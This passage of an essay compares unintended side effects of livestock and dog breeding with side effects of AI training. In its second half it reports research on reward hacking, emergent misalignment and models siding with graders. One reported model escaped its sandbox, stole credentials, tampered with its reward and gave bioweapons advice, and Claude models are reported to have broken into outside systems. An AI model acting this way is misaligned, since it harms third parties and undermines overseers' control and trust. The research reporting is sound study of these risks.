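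Selection for weight also changed behaviour in ways nobody had intended. When researchers force-fed newly hatched chicks, those from a low-weight line could take 150% more than they ate by choice, while those from a high-weight line could take no extra, apparently because they were already eating as much as their guts could hold. In a standard test of fear, turkeys selected for weight stayed motionless longer than unselected turkeys, a sign of greater fear.

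Side effects on temperament can also be favourable. According to *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*, selection for juvenile weight reduced aggression in one study of poultry. But selection for lean growth in pigs favoured more fearful and excitable animals, and the findings on egg production and aggression conflict. So we can't predict which way temperament will change just from knowing that breeders selected for production.

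The amount of harm depends heavily on which trait breeders select for. In one comparison, 28% of male chickens from a line selected for weight at six weeks had severe dyschondroplasia, compared with 3% in a line selected for efficient use of feed, where fewer birds also died. Selecting for efficiency has risks of its own, since fast-growing birds that need little feed for their weight are prone to heart failure. Still, breeders can get more meat in several ways, some of which do much less harm to the birds' legs.

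Breeders did not always stop when they noticed harm. Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the females' backs during mating. The industry could have selected for lighter males, but lighter birds would have cost money, so it switched entirely to artificial insemination, which let it keep selecting for weight. The harm was easy to see, so better detection would not have helped.

Rauw and colleagues estimated that genetic trends in commercial livestock take five to ten years to change after breeders change a programme's goals. More than two decades later, *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) still described fertility, welfare and health as neglected because past breeding goals had centred on growth.

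### Milk and fertility

Dairy cattle provide better evidence about cause, because researchers kept an unselected herd for comparison. Between 1964 and 2004, the annual milk yield of American Holsteins rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms, and the time cows took to conceive rose by about 30 days. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* describes two groups that the University of Minnesota kept under the same conditions from 1964. Yield rose and fertility fell in the group selected for milk, as they did nationally, but neither changed in the unselected group.

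This is strong evidence that selection caused much of the decline, although the size of the effect is uncertain. In one of the selection experiments that Rauw and colleagues compiled, which had only 20 cows, high-yielding cows took 217 days to conceive after calving, compared with 74 for the others. In a much larger experiment with Jersey cattle, the figures were 110 and 99 days, and another experiment showed no significant difference in the trend. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* also lists changes in physiology and nutrition among the likely causes of the national decline.

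The problem took decades to become clear, partly because farm records hid it. Many data sets included only cows that had conceived and calved normally, which left out the worst cases. Farmers also gave their best milkers more chances to conceive and culled them less readily. The problem may also have been small at first. Studies using data from before 1970 mostly showed little or no relation between yield and fertility, while later studies, with higher yields, more often reported a conflict between the two. A careful breeder who checked for side effects in 1965 could have found none and wrongly concluded that there would be none in 1995.

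Denmark, Finland and Sweden began including fertility in their selection index in 1994. A selection index is a weighted score that combines several traits, so a bull whose daughters give plenty of milk but rarely conceive can rank below one whose daughters give less milk but conceive more easily. The United States introduced a national genetic evaluation for fertility in 2003, according to *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index summarizing fertility outcomes*. A breeding textbook on the Dutch platform Groen Kennisnet dates general recognition of the problem to around 2000 and calls the response "corrective breeding".

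Fertility was hard to restore because its heritability is very low, typically below 5%. Suppose heritability is 0.30 for milk and 0.04 for fertility, the two traits have an unfavourable genetic correlation of 0.4, and breeders again select the top 10% as parents. By the formula, selecting for milk alone then worsens fertility by about 0.08 standard deviations a generation, while selecting for fertility alone improves it by about 0.07. On these figures, even breeders who gave up all progress in milk would restore fertility no faster than they had reduced it.

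By then, though, breeders also had genomic selection, which estimates an animal's breeding value from its DNA. It arrived around 2010 and made it easier to improve several traits together. *Identification of Loci and Pathways Associated with Heifer Conception Rate* reports that the share of inseminations that succeed in heifers (young cows that have not yet calved) fell from about 60% in 1950 to 52% in the early 2000s. It has risen by 6 percentage points since the trait entered American selection indices in 2014, which recovers three quarters of the loss. Better management may have contributed, and older cows still conceive far less easily than heifers. But breeders could improve fertility without abandoning high-yielding cattle, by recording it and giving it some weight in selection.

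### Hens and the wrong unit of selection

A breeder who measures the right trait can still go wrong by measuring it in individuals instead of groups. An egg farmer who keeps hens in shared cages earns money from the whole cage's eggs. If the breeder ranks hens individually, a hen can rank highly by taking food from her cage mates or injuring them.

Geneticists therefore separate the effect of a hen's genes on her own performance (her direct effect) from their effect on the performance of each cage mate (her associative effect). Suppose a hen lays 10 more eggs than average, but her bullying makes each of her eight cage mates lay 3 fewer. The cage then produces 14 fewer eggs because of her. If breeders choose her as a parent for her own egg count, they also breed for bullying.

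In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) described an experiment begun in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. Hens with the same father lived together in a cage, and Muir kept or rejected each family as a whole. The share of hens that died within a year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement coming by the third. The sixth-generation rate was almost the same as the 9.1% in an unselected line whose hens lived alone, with no cage mates to attack them.

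Egg production rose as well, from 91 to 237 eggs per hen over the year. The average hen survived for 348 days, up from 169, and laid on 68% of those days, up from 52%. Longer survival alone would have raised production to about 180 eggs, so it accounts for most of the gain. Muir also concluded that farmers might no longer need to trim the hens' beaks, a common way to limit injuries from pecking.

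Muir did not run a parallel line of individually selected hens, so this experiment cannot show how individual selection would have turned out. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports such a comparison in Japanese quail, which researchers selected for weight while restricting access to the feeder. In one line they considered only each bird's direct effect on its own weight, and after six generations the birds were no heavier and more of them were dying. In another line they also counted each bird's effect on its companions, and weight rose.

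*MULTILEVEL SELECTION WITH KIN AND NON-KIN GROUPS, EXPERIMENTAL RESULTS WITH JAPANESE QUAIL* reports a later experiment that used the same selection method throughout and varied only whether the birds lived with relatives or with random companions. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection among birds living with relatives and by 0.13 grams among the others. An aggressive bird that lives with its relatives is likely to have aggressive companions, so the harm its genes do shows up in its own family's results. When its companions are random, that harm falls on other families.

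Of all these cases, the hens best support optimism about repair. The harm was severe, but it was visible within a year, and Muir removed most of it in a few generations by changing what he counted. Commercial breeders have since adopted similar aims. The Rhode Island Red line in *Genetic architecture of backfat thickness in laying hens* spends its first laying period in group housing, and its breeding goal includes survival and behaviour, as most commercial goals now do.

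The hens also show how a selector can get a bad disposition by rewarding good results. Hendrycks's law-breaking agent, which earns more for its customer at other people's expense, is like the bullying hen because both are scored without counting the harm they do to others. Fixing this requires someone who can measure that harm and has a reason to count it. An egg farmer has such a reason, because the injured hens are also the farmer's property.

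### One bull's hidden mutation

Breeding can spread a harmful gene even when the chosen trait doesn't cause the harm. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein dairy bull born in 1962, had more than 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and 2 million great-granddaughters through artificial insemination, according to *A Review of Selected Genes with Known Effects on Performance and Health*. He also carried one faulty copy of *APAF1*, a gene that embryos need in order to develop.

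The fault is recessive. A cow with one faulty copy is healthy, and each of her calves has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A fetus with two faulty copies dies, usually between day 60 and day 200 of pregnancy. In *Identification of a nonsense mutation in APAF1*, Adams, Sonstegard and colleagues (2016) estimated that the mutation had caused 525,000 spontaneous abortions worldwide over 35 years and cost the industry about $420 million.

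These losses went unexplained for so long because each farm had very few of them. When 8% of Holsteins carried the mutation, random mating would have paired two carriers about once in 156 matings. A quarter of the resulting fetuses would have had two faulty copies, so the mutation would have ended about one pregnancy in 625. No farmer could have noticed so few among the pregnancies that cows lose for other reasons.

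Researchers found the fault in DNA data that companies had collected from hundreds of thousands of dairy cattle. *Bovine Exome Sequence Analysis and Targeted SNP Genotyping of Recessive Fertility Defects* describes how the data revealed stretches of chromosome that many cattle carried in one copy but none carried in two, presumably because animals with two copies died before birth. In August 2011, 49 years after Chief's birth, breed associations began reporting which cattle carried these stretches. The US Department of Agriculture traced one of the stretches to Chief. Scientists who had already sequenced his genome then took less than 24 hours to find a likely mutation, UC Davis reports.

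The problem was easy to fix once breeders could test for carriers, because they could avoid those animals and keep the other genes Chief had passed on. By 2015 the share of carriers had fallen fourfold, to 2%. Under random mating, that would cut the share of pregnancies lost sixteenfold, to about one in 10,000.

Nobody could have predicted this from the formula for a correlated response. Breeders wanted Chief's milk genes but also got the rest of his genome. A different bull would have brought different hidden faults. The damage was so large because so many cows descended from Chief. American maize growers ran a comparable risk when they planted hybrids that shared a susceptibility to blight.

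### Foxes bred for tameness

Farm animals mostly show what happens to dispositions when breeders select for something else. Belyaev's silver foxes are more direct evidence because he selected for the disposition itself. He started with 30 males and 100 females and bred from those that reacted least fearfully when a person put a hand into the cage. Within about ten generations, he had foxes that sought human attention.

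The fox experiment succeeded as a test of whether people can breed for a disposition. The selected foxes inherit differences in how they develop socially, including in the period when cubs most readily form bonds. *Being a Dog* reports that they also have much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood than unselected foxes. This suggests that selection changed the fear itself as well as the outward reaction.

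The experiment became famous because the tame foxes reportedly also developed floppy ears, curled tails and white patches, traits that Darwin had noticed in many domesticated animals. Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome, and many took the foxes as proof that selection for tameness alone produces it. If they were right, the foxes would be a striking example of correlated response.

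*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) showed that this account depends on a mistake about where the foxes came from. Belyaev's founders came from Soviet fur farms, not from the wild as popular versions say. The farm stock descended from foxes that people had bred on Prince Edward Island in Canada since the late nineteenth century. Photographs and records show that the Canadian foxes were already unusually friendly, and some had white patches or floppy ears. Belyaev then favoured exceptionally calm animals as founders.

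Lord and colleagues set three criteria for counting a trait as a side effect of tameness. The trait must appear or rise sharply when selection for tameness begins, it must be more common in the selected animals, and tamer individuals must be more likely to have it. They found no species that met all three. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears that stayed floppy for longer than usual were rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. Both populations were small enough that chance alone could have produced even large genetic differences between them.

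Other researchers have defended parts of the older view. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but considers the tests too restrictive. *The domestication of the larynx* cites a similar experiment with wild-caught rats, in which selecting for tameness also changed other behaviour and physiology. But a small study of fox skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, supports Lord and colleagues on when the changes arose, since the farmed foxes differed more from wild foxes than the selected and unselected farm lines differed from each other.

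The critique weakens the pessimist's case, because the foxes' ears and tails are no longer firm proof that selecting for one disposition brings many unexpected traits with it. It also weakens the optimist's claim that a wild animal can be made friendly in ten generations, because Belyaev was increasing a friendliness that was already present. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and he gave up.

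The foxes suffered little apparent harm from selection for tameness. About 16% of the selected foxes had a longer breeding season, and no cubs from matings outside the normal season survived. The most worrying trait, a tendency to hold the head askew, sometimes appeared when Canadian farmers crossed two foxes with white markings. Belyaev later saw it in his own foxes. It seems to be linked to coat colour, which the Canadian farmers had selected for deliberately, and there is no evidence that tameness causes it.

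The fox experiment went well partly because Belyaev's test closely matched his goal. He wanted foxes that were calm around people, and he watched how they behaved around people. Broiler breeders weighed their birds, which gave them no information about the birds' legs or fears.

### What a dog's breed predicts

Dogs are the optimists' favourite example, but breed explained only about 9% of the variation in behaviour between individual dogs in *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (Morrill, Hekman and colleagues, 2022). The study used owners' answers about 18,385 dogs and DNA from 2,155 of them to test common beliefs, such as that a golden retriever is friendly because breeders made it so.

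For friendliness towards people, 40% of golden retrievers scored in the top quarter of all the dogs, compared with 22% of mixed-breed dogs. The breed's reputation therefore has some basis, but most golden retrievers are not in the friendliest quarter. Breed was more useful for predicting biddability, meaning how readily a dog follows human direction. It was almost useless for predicting how easily a dog reacts to something frightening or annoying, the trait a cautious parent might most want to know about.

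Genes still have a considerable influence on temperament. Genetic differences accounted for about 67% of the variation in friendliness towards people, give or take 13 percentage points. Both findings can be true because most of the genetic variation lies within breeds. Two golden retrievers can share the genes for a golden coat and still differ a great deal in the genes that affect friendliness.

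This is largely because modern breeds are less than 160 years old, and their breeders selected mainly for appearance and pure ancestry. For much longer before that, people had chosen dogs for work such as herding and hunting, and Morrill and colleagues think most of the behaviour people associate with breeds comes from that earlier period. The 9% figure is poor evidence that selection for temperament fails, because most modern breeders were not selecting for it. It is better evidence that a label such as "retriever" can lead people to assume more about a disposition than selection has achieved.

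The 9% figure also leaves out anything that all dogs have in common. If thousands of years of selection made every breed more tolerant of people than wolves are, that change would not count as a difference between breeds. The figure is therefore the wrong evidence against the whole idea of breeding friendly animals, because it compares breeds with each other rather than dogs with wolves.

Owners' answers are limited evidence, since someone who expects a Labrador to be friendly may describe it that way. Morrill and colleagues addressed this by studying dogs whose ancestry was so mixed that people could rarely guess it from their looks. Border collie ancestry still made these dogs more biddable, which suggests a genetic effect. Labrador ancestry had no significant effect on friendliness towards people, so the Labrador's reputation may come partly from how owners raise their dogs or what they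 expect to see. The survey also covered only pets, whereas more than 80% of the world's dogs live and breed without human control.

Selecting for behaviour can work much faster than the history of show breeds suggests. Lord and colleagues cite a study in which breeding from nervous dogs changed behaviour within three generations. In *Heritability and Genome-Wide Association Study of Dog Behavioral Phenotypes*, Bhowmik, Cook and colleagues (2024) tested 615 dogs in commercial kennels for fear of strangers and of unfamiliar objects, and they think breeders could select for better behaviour there too. They observed how each dog reacted, which is an advantage over relying on breed. A kennel that wants calm puppies can breed its calmest dogs, but it still has to test the puppies because some will be nervous.

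## Checking whether AI training has the same side effects

AI training is easier to test for side effects than breeding was. The University of Minnesota had to keep a second group of cows for decades to learn how selection for milk affected fertility. An AI researcher can copy a model exactly, train the copies differently and compare them. Experiments of this kind from 2025 and 2026 have found side effects, some harmful and some welcome.

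### Agents that became cheaper and less accurate

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) applied selection to instructions instead of models. Each run had 20 agents, all using the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each task. They started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent replaced it. The language model wrote the new agent's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

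One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market charged one unit for each token of output and nothing for wrong answers. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although the market set no price on accuracy. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

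The agents could not have planned this, because nobody told them how the market paid or whether their answers were right. An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents with terser prompts lasted longer, so they became parents more often. Their answers got worse because language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, which takes tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82.

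Pilgrim and colleagues chose this link because researchers already knew about it, and they wanted to show a correlated response whose mechanism they understood. The experiment therefore confirms that selection for one trait can ruin another without anyone intending it, but we can't learn from it how often unknown links do harm. Pilgrim and colleagues expect other links to be harder to anticipate.

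The rewriting might have changed the agents even without selection, for instance if the language model tended to make every prompt more elaborate. To check, the researchers ran a neutral condition with no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but rewriting alone may well make agents more careful. If so, the 27-point fall in the token market understates the effect of selection, which is better measured by the 57-point gap between that market's final accuracy and the neutral condition's. Likewise, selection would account for only about 27 of the 57 points that agents gained in the market that fined mistakes.

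Hendrycks predicted that competition would produce selfish AI agents. None of the agents that survived the token market was pursuing its own interest, though they look selfish because they save money by giving useless answers. The market also falls between the breeder scenario and the ecosystem scenario, because people wrote the payment rules but did not choose any of the agents.

The study used one model and one kind of task, and arithmetic skill is more an ability than a disposition. Customers who check answers would soon stop using an agent that is wrong nine times out of ten. The result is more worrying for work that customers cannot or do not check.

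### A habit that came with correct answers

In the simulated market, selection acted on prompts and left the model's parameters alone. Soubki and colleagues looked for correlated responses in reinforcement learning, which does change the parameters. For a trait that is visible in a model's answers, their version of the Price equation is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is the amount of the trait in an answer, T is its average over all answers, and ω is the factor by which one training update multiplies an answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's guess, and an update makes those answers 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The covariance is then 0.05, so agreement rises from 50% to 55%. Under this equation, agreement rises whenever an update favours answers that contain it, whether or not the developer intended that.

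Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. The prompts included a hint, presented as another person's suggestion. Depending on the run, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They then tested each trained model on 512 questions with wrong hints. Five of the nine models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with less accurate hints, or with none, hardly reacted to the wrong hints.

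The pattern fits the incentives, because following a hint beats guessing randomly among four options only if the hints are right more than 25% of the time. The models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, which shows that they could learn the arithmetic. Chance also mattered, since only some of the runs with equally accurate hints produced the habit.

This habit arose because hints were linked to correct answers in the training tasks, so a developer who notices the problem can change the tasks, for example by including more wrong hints. The case of the silent calculators is different because the link between tokens and accuracy comes from how the model works.

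The equation explains changes after they happen but does not predict them. In a second experiment, though, measurements taken before training indicated the direction of change. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of another small model as it trained on word problems. Features that were correlated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, those correlated with wrong answers generally became weaker, and unrelated ones stayed near their starting level. The size of the change was harder to predict, as it is in livestock.

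### Narrow training with broad effects

Following hints is a fairly mild fault. Emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad behaviour, is more serious. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in areas unrelated to code.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, after fine-tuning on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. On a separate test of honesty, the model's score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

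These results show that different kinds of bad behaviour are linked inside a model, much as growth and leg weakness are linked in broilers, so a developer who accidentally rewards one kind may get several. They don't show that rewarding good behaviour produces bad behaviour, because the researchers trained for bad behaviour on purpose.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment was broad but uneven across test questions. They could use the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. If this holds up in larger studies, developers could look for some side effects before causing them, a warning dairy breeders did not have about fertility in 1965.

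The study of Llama also tried to repair the model with steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it is answering. Two versions of steering towards honesty raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above where it had been before the bad training. But the share of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%, so the model had regained its honesty without regaining its other good traits.

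### When cheating in training spreads

AI training can reward bad conduct by accident, because graders make mistakes. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, if a grader checks a program on only three inputs, a model can get full marks by writing a program that just prints the three expected outputs. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to.

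*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that learning to cheat on training tasks can cause emergent misalignment. A model that learned to cheat also misbehaved in other ways. This is closer to an ordinary accident than fine-tuning on insecure code is, because the bad behavior comes from a flaw in the reward.

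A later experiment at Anthropic tested the idea on a much larger scale. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models with reinforcement learning, using 80 environments from the company's real training that they knew were hackable. They consider the result a plausible example of what a normal run might produce if Anthropic had made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

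The model learned to cheat. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. One of these tests recreated the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The model also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack, so the training is very likely the cause.

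The same model that misbehaved when it could gain a high score appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader and no such score to gain. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research, and ordinary alignment tests hardly revealed that anything was wrong.

#### Inoculation prompting

The most obvious remedy is to find and close the loopholes. Qi and colleagues think this becomes harder as models improve and training grows, so developers also need ways to limit the damage from cheating they miss. One such method is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that permits or even requests the cheating, and leaves it out when people use the model. The model still learns to cheat on the training task, but it learns to do so as a way of following instructions rather than getting round them.

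Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses selection to explain why this could work. If the instructions forbid cheating but the grader rewards it, training favours a model that ignores the developer's wishes, because it scores higher than one that respects them. If the instructions permit cheating, the respectful model can score just as well, so training selects against it less strongly.

With inoculation, a sentence in a language model's prompt can change which traits spread together. Breeders have no equivalent way to separate two effects of the same gene. This is one of the better reasons to think that developers can avoid problems that breeders could not. But inoculation is only a partial remedy, since *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites later work in which models still generalised badly after it.

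#### Penalties and their alternative

Developers can also have a monitor watch the training and penalise the cheating it detects. But a penalty favours cheating that the monitor misses, which Müller and colleagues compare to antibiotics favouring resistant bacteria.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When the monitor flags an answer as a hack, their method stores what the model learns from it in a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, this prevented hacks, including some that the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors, so we don't yet know whether the method would work on a model the size of Opus.

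### Models that side with their grader

The Opus experiment raises the more general possibility that a model learns to produce whatever it predicts a grader will reward, and behaves well only because good behaviour usually scores well. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an honest one give the same answers as long as the grader rewards honesty.

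Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. A model that follows its developer's wishes should become more honest after the first set, and one that follows its grader should become more honest after the second.

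They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of changing the grader's description therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

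Without any invented documents, the late version broke its promise about 87% of the time. It was normally about as dishonest as a model trained to expect no reward for honesty.

The same shift appeared, on average, across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The late versions sided more with the grader against users or the developer, but their responses to conflicts without a grader changed little. In a separate experiment with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, training to hack rewards raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

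This is the clearest evidence that ordinary reward, with no deliberate attempt to teach anything bad, can make a disposition worse. But the o3 versions were unfinished products, the strength of the trend varied between tests, and the method works by giving the model false beliefs, which may have effects of their own. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So some training runs produce reward-seeking and others apparently don't, and nobody has yet established why.

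#### Why the trait might spread

One hypothesis is that varied training encourages reward seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same total amount of training, more variety favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

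The equation that Reflection AI fitted to its own training gives a rough idea of why. It implies that the training needed before a rare behaviour becomes common is roughly proportional to 1/π, where π is the behaviour's starting share. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts in 1% of the answers there, while reasoning about the grader starts in 0.01% of answers everywhere. If both get the same advantage and all the training happens in that environment, the trick becomes common about 100 times sooner.

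Now suppose the developer spreads the same training over 1,000 environments, each with its own trick. The model practises each trick a thousandth as much as before, but it practises reasoning about the grader in every environment. That reasoning now takes over about ten times sooner than the tricks do. *Physics of RL* describes a similar toy model, in which enough variety makes up for a behaviour being very rare at the start.

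If this is right, a developer who keeps adding varied tasks may remove small faults, such as following hints, while encouraging the larger fault of reasoning about the grader. Varied tasks are the standard remedy for narrow habits because a habit that earns reward in one environment fails in another, but reasoning about the grader earns reward in all of them.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, studied what happens when the grader's target itself is wrong. In their model, a population must divide itself between two actions, and the best share for the first action, p, is the probability that it succeeds. The growth that the population loses in each generation by choosing a share f instead is

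R = p · log(p/f) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If the right share is 50% but the evaluator's target is 70%, the loss is about 0.087 a generation. After ten generations the population would typically be about 42% of the size it could have been. Lo and Zhao proved that when agents generate more variants of themselves and keep the best, they reach the wrong target sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. This is a theoretical result about a simple model, but it matches the poultry cases, where selecting harder on a hen's own egg count would not have made her gentler.

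### Good traits spread too

Links between traits can also help developers. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on good conduct to an otherwise ordinary run at OpenAI. The added training used realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. A comparison model started from the same point and received the same amount of reinforcement learning, but without the added conversations.

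The model with the extra training did better on 44 of 53 alignment benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking that differed from anything in the added data. When the researchers used only conversations about health, the model's conduct also improved in unrelated areas. When they left out health and science, its answers about health still improved. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, and it suggests that good traits are linked to one another as bad ones are. It is the most encouraging result for the optimists, because when traits are linked this way, a breeder can improve many of them by selecting for only a few.

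The improvement also held up in some further tests. Prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful character had less effect on it than on the comparison model. After the model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, its behavior outside medicine worsened far less than that of a model without the training. But that other model had received no reinforcement learning, so the difference may come partly from reinforcement learning in general.

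OpenAI ran this study on its own models. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the core experiments with open models and new training data. The results were the same with GPT-OSS-20B but much weaker with other models. Samyani and Jozdien attribute the weaker results mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve.

Models in everyday use have also been improving. On Jagadeesh and colleagues' measure of good traits, GPT-5.5 Thinking (April 2026) did substantially better than o3 (April 2025). In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged "most current large language models" to be "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub 2025). He said he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical human, though he remained very worried about future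 models. This is one expert's judgement, but he spends his time looking for misalignment and has little reason to overstate how well aligned the models are.

#### A developer that rejected its own model

Developers can also select after training, by withholding models that do badly in tests. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

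OpenAI was trying to train a well-behaved model and got one that was not good enough to release. That counts against the claim that selectors get the disposition they select for. But the company found the problem in testing and gave up a planned launch because of it. The turkey industry, by contrast, saw the harm it was causing and kept breeding heavier birds. The case therefore gives optimists more support for careful selection among trained models than for confidence in training.

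OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Rejecting bad models protects the public only from faults that tests reveal, so it matters a lot what a developer can conclude when a model passes.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses of the model would produce about 300,000 failures.

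The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 uses. In general, n clean trials give a limit of about 3/n, so a developer would need about three billion of them to show that a model fails no more than once in a billion uses. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of traits that pass from model to model through distillation, makes the same calculation for ordinary traits. None of 300 answers from the original model showed the trait, and the study concludes that the true rate is below 1.3%. That is higher than the 1% given by the 3/n rule because the study uses a slightly more cautious formula.

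These limits are too low if the trials resemble one another. If the 10,000 trials consist of 100 situations repeated 100 times each, a fault that depends on the situation has only 100 chances to appear. The upper limit on the share of situations that trigger it is then about 3%, not 0.03%.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real outside system. If each incident occupied one record, a random sample of 10,000 records would have had only about a one-in-five chance of including any of them. The search also missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found that incident in August, while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator.

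Testers can also try to provoke bad behavior. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations designed to bring out serious misconduct in models from six developers (Anthropic, 2026). Such tests don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the situations are deliberately unusual.

Repeated testing weakens the evidence further. Suppose a developer has ten candidate models that each fail once in 1,000 uses on average, and gives each one 1,000 trials. Each model has a 37% chance of passing with no failures, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 99%. A developer who keeps testing until a model passes may therefore release one that is no better than those it rejected, unless it tests that model again on new trials.

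These calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. Reward-seeking threatens that assumption, because the Opus-sized model appeared aligned when it had nothing to gain from misbehaving. Suppose one use in a thousand offers a model a high score for doing something harmful, and the tests include no such situation. Then 10,000 clean trials put no limit on how often the model misbehaves in those situations, and over a billion uses it could do so a million times.

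## When organisms escape or are released

Breeders select animals under farm conditions, and a trait that suits a farm may not last outside one. The optimists' second claim is that a disposition persists when conditions change. To test this properly, someone would have to breed animals for gentleness, then let them mate freely for many generations while continuing to measure their temperament. The best-known escapes and releases did not test the claim this way, because nobody had yet bred the organisms to be gentle. They still show how fast behaviour can change once people stop choosing the parents.

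### The African bees

In the 1950s Brazilian beekeepers kept mainly European honeybees, which produced little honey in the tropics. *The African Honey Bee* (Schneider, DeGrandi-Hoffman and Smith, 2004) describes how government departments and beekeeping cooperatives looked for a better bee and chose one from southern Africa. The geneticist Warwick Kerr went there in 1956 to collect queens.

African bees were known for high honey yields. *The African Bees* (Kempff Mercado, 1973) cites a report of 15 selected African colonies that averaged 131 kilograms of honey a year. Italian bees in one well-organised Bolivian district averaged about 40 kilograms. African bees were also known to be fierce, and according to Time's *Danger from the African Queens*, Kerr planned to crossbreed them to produce a gentler bee.

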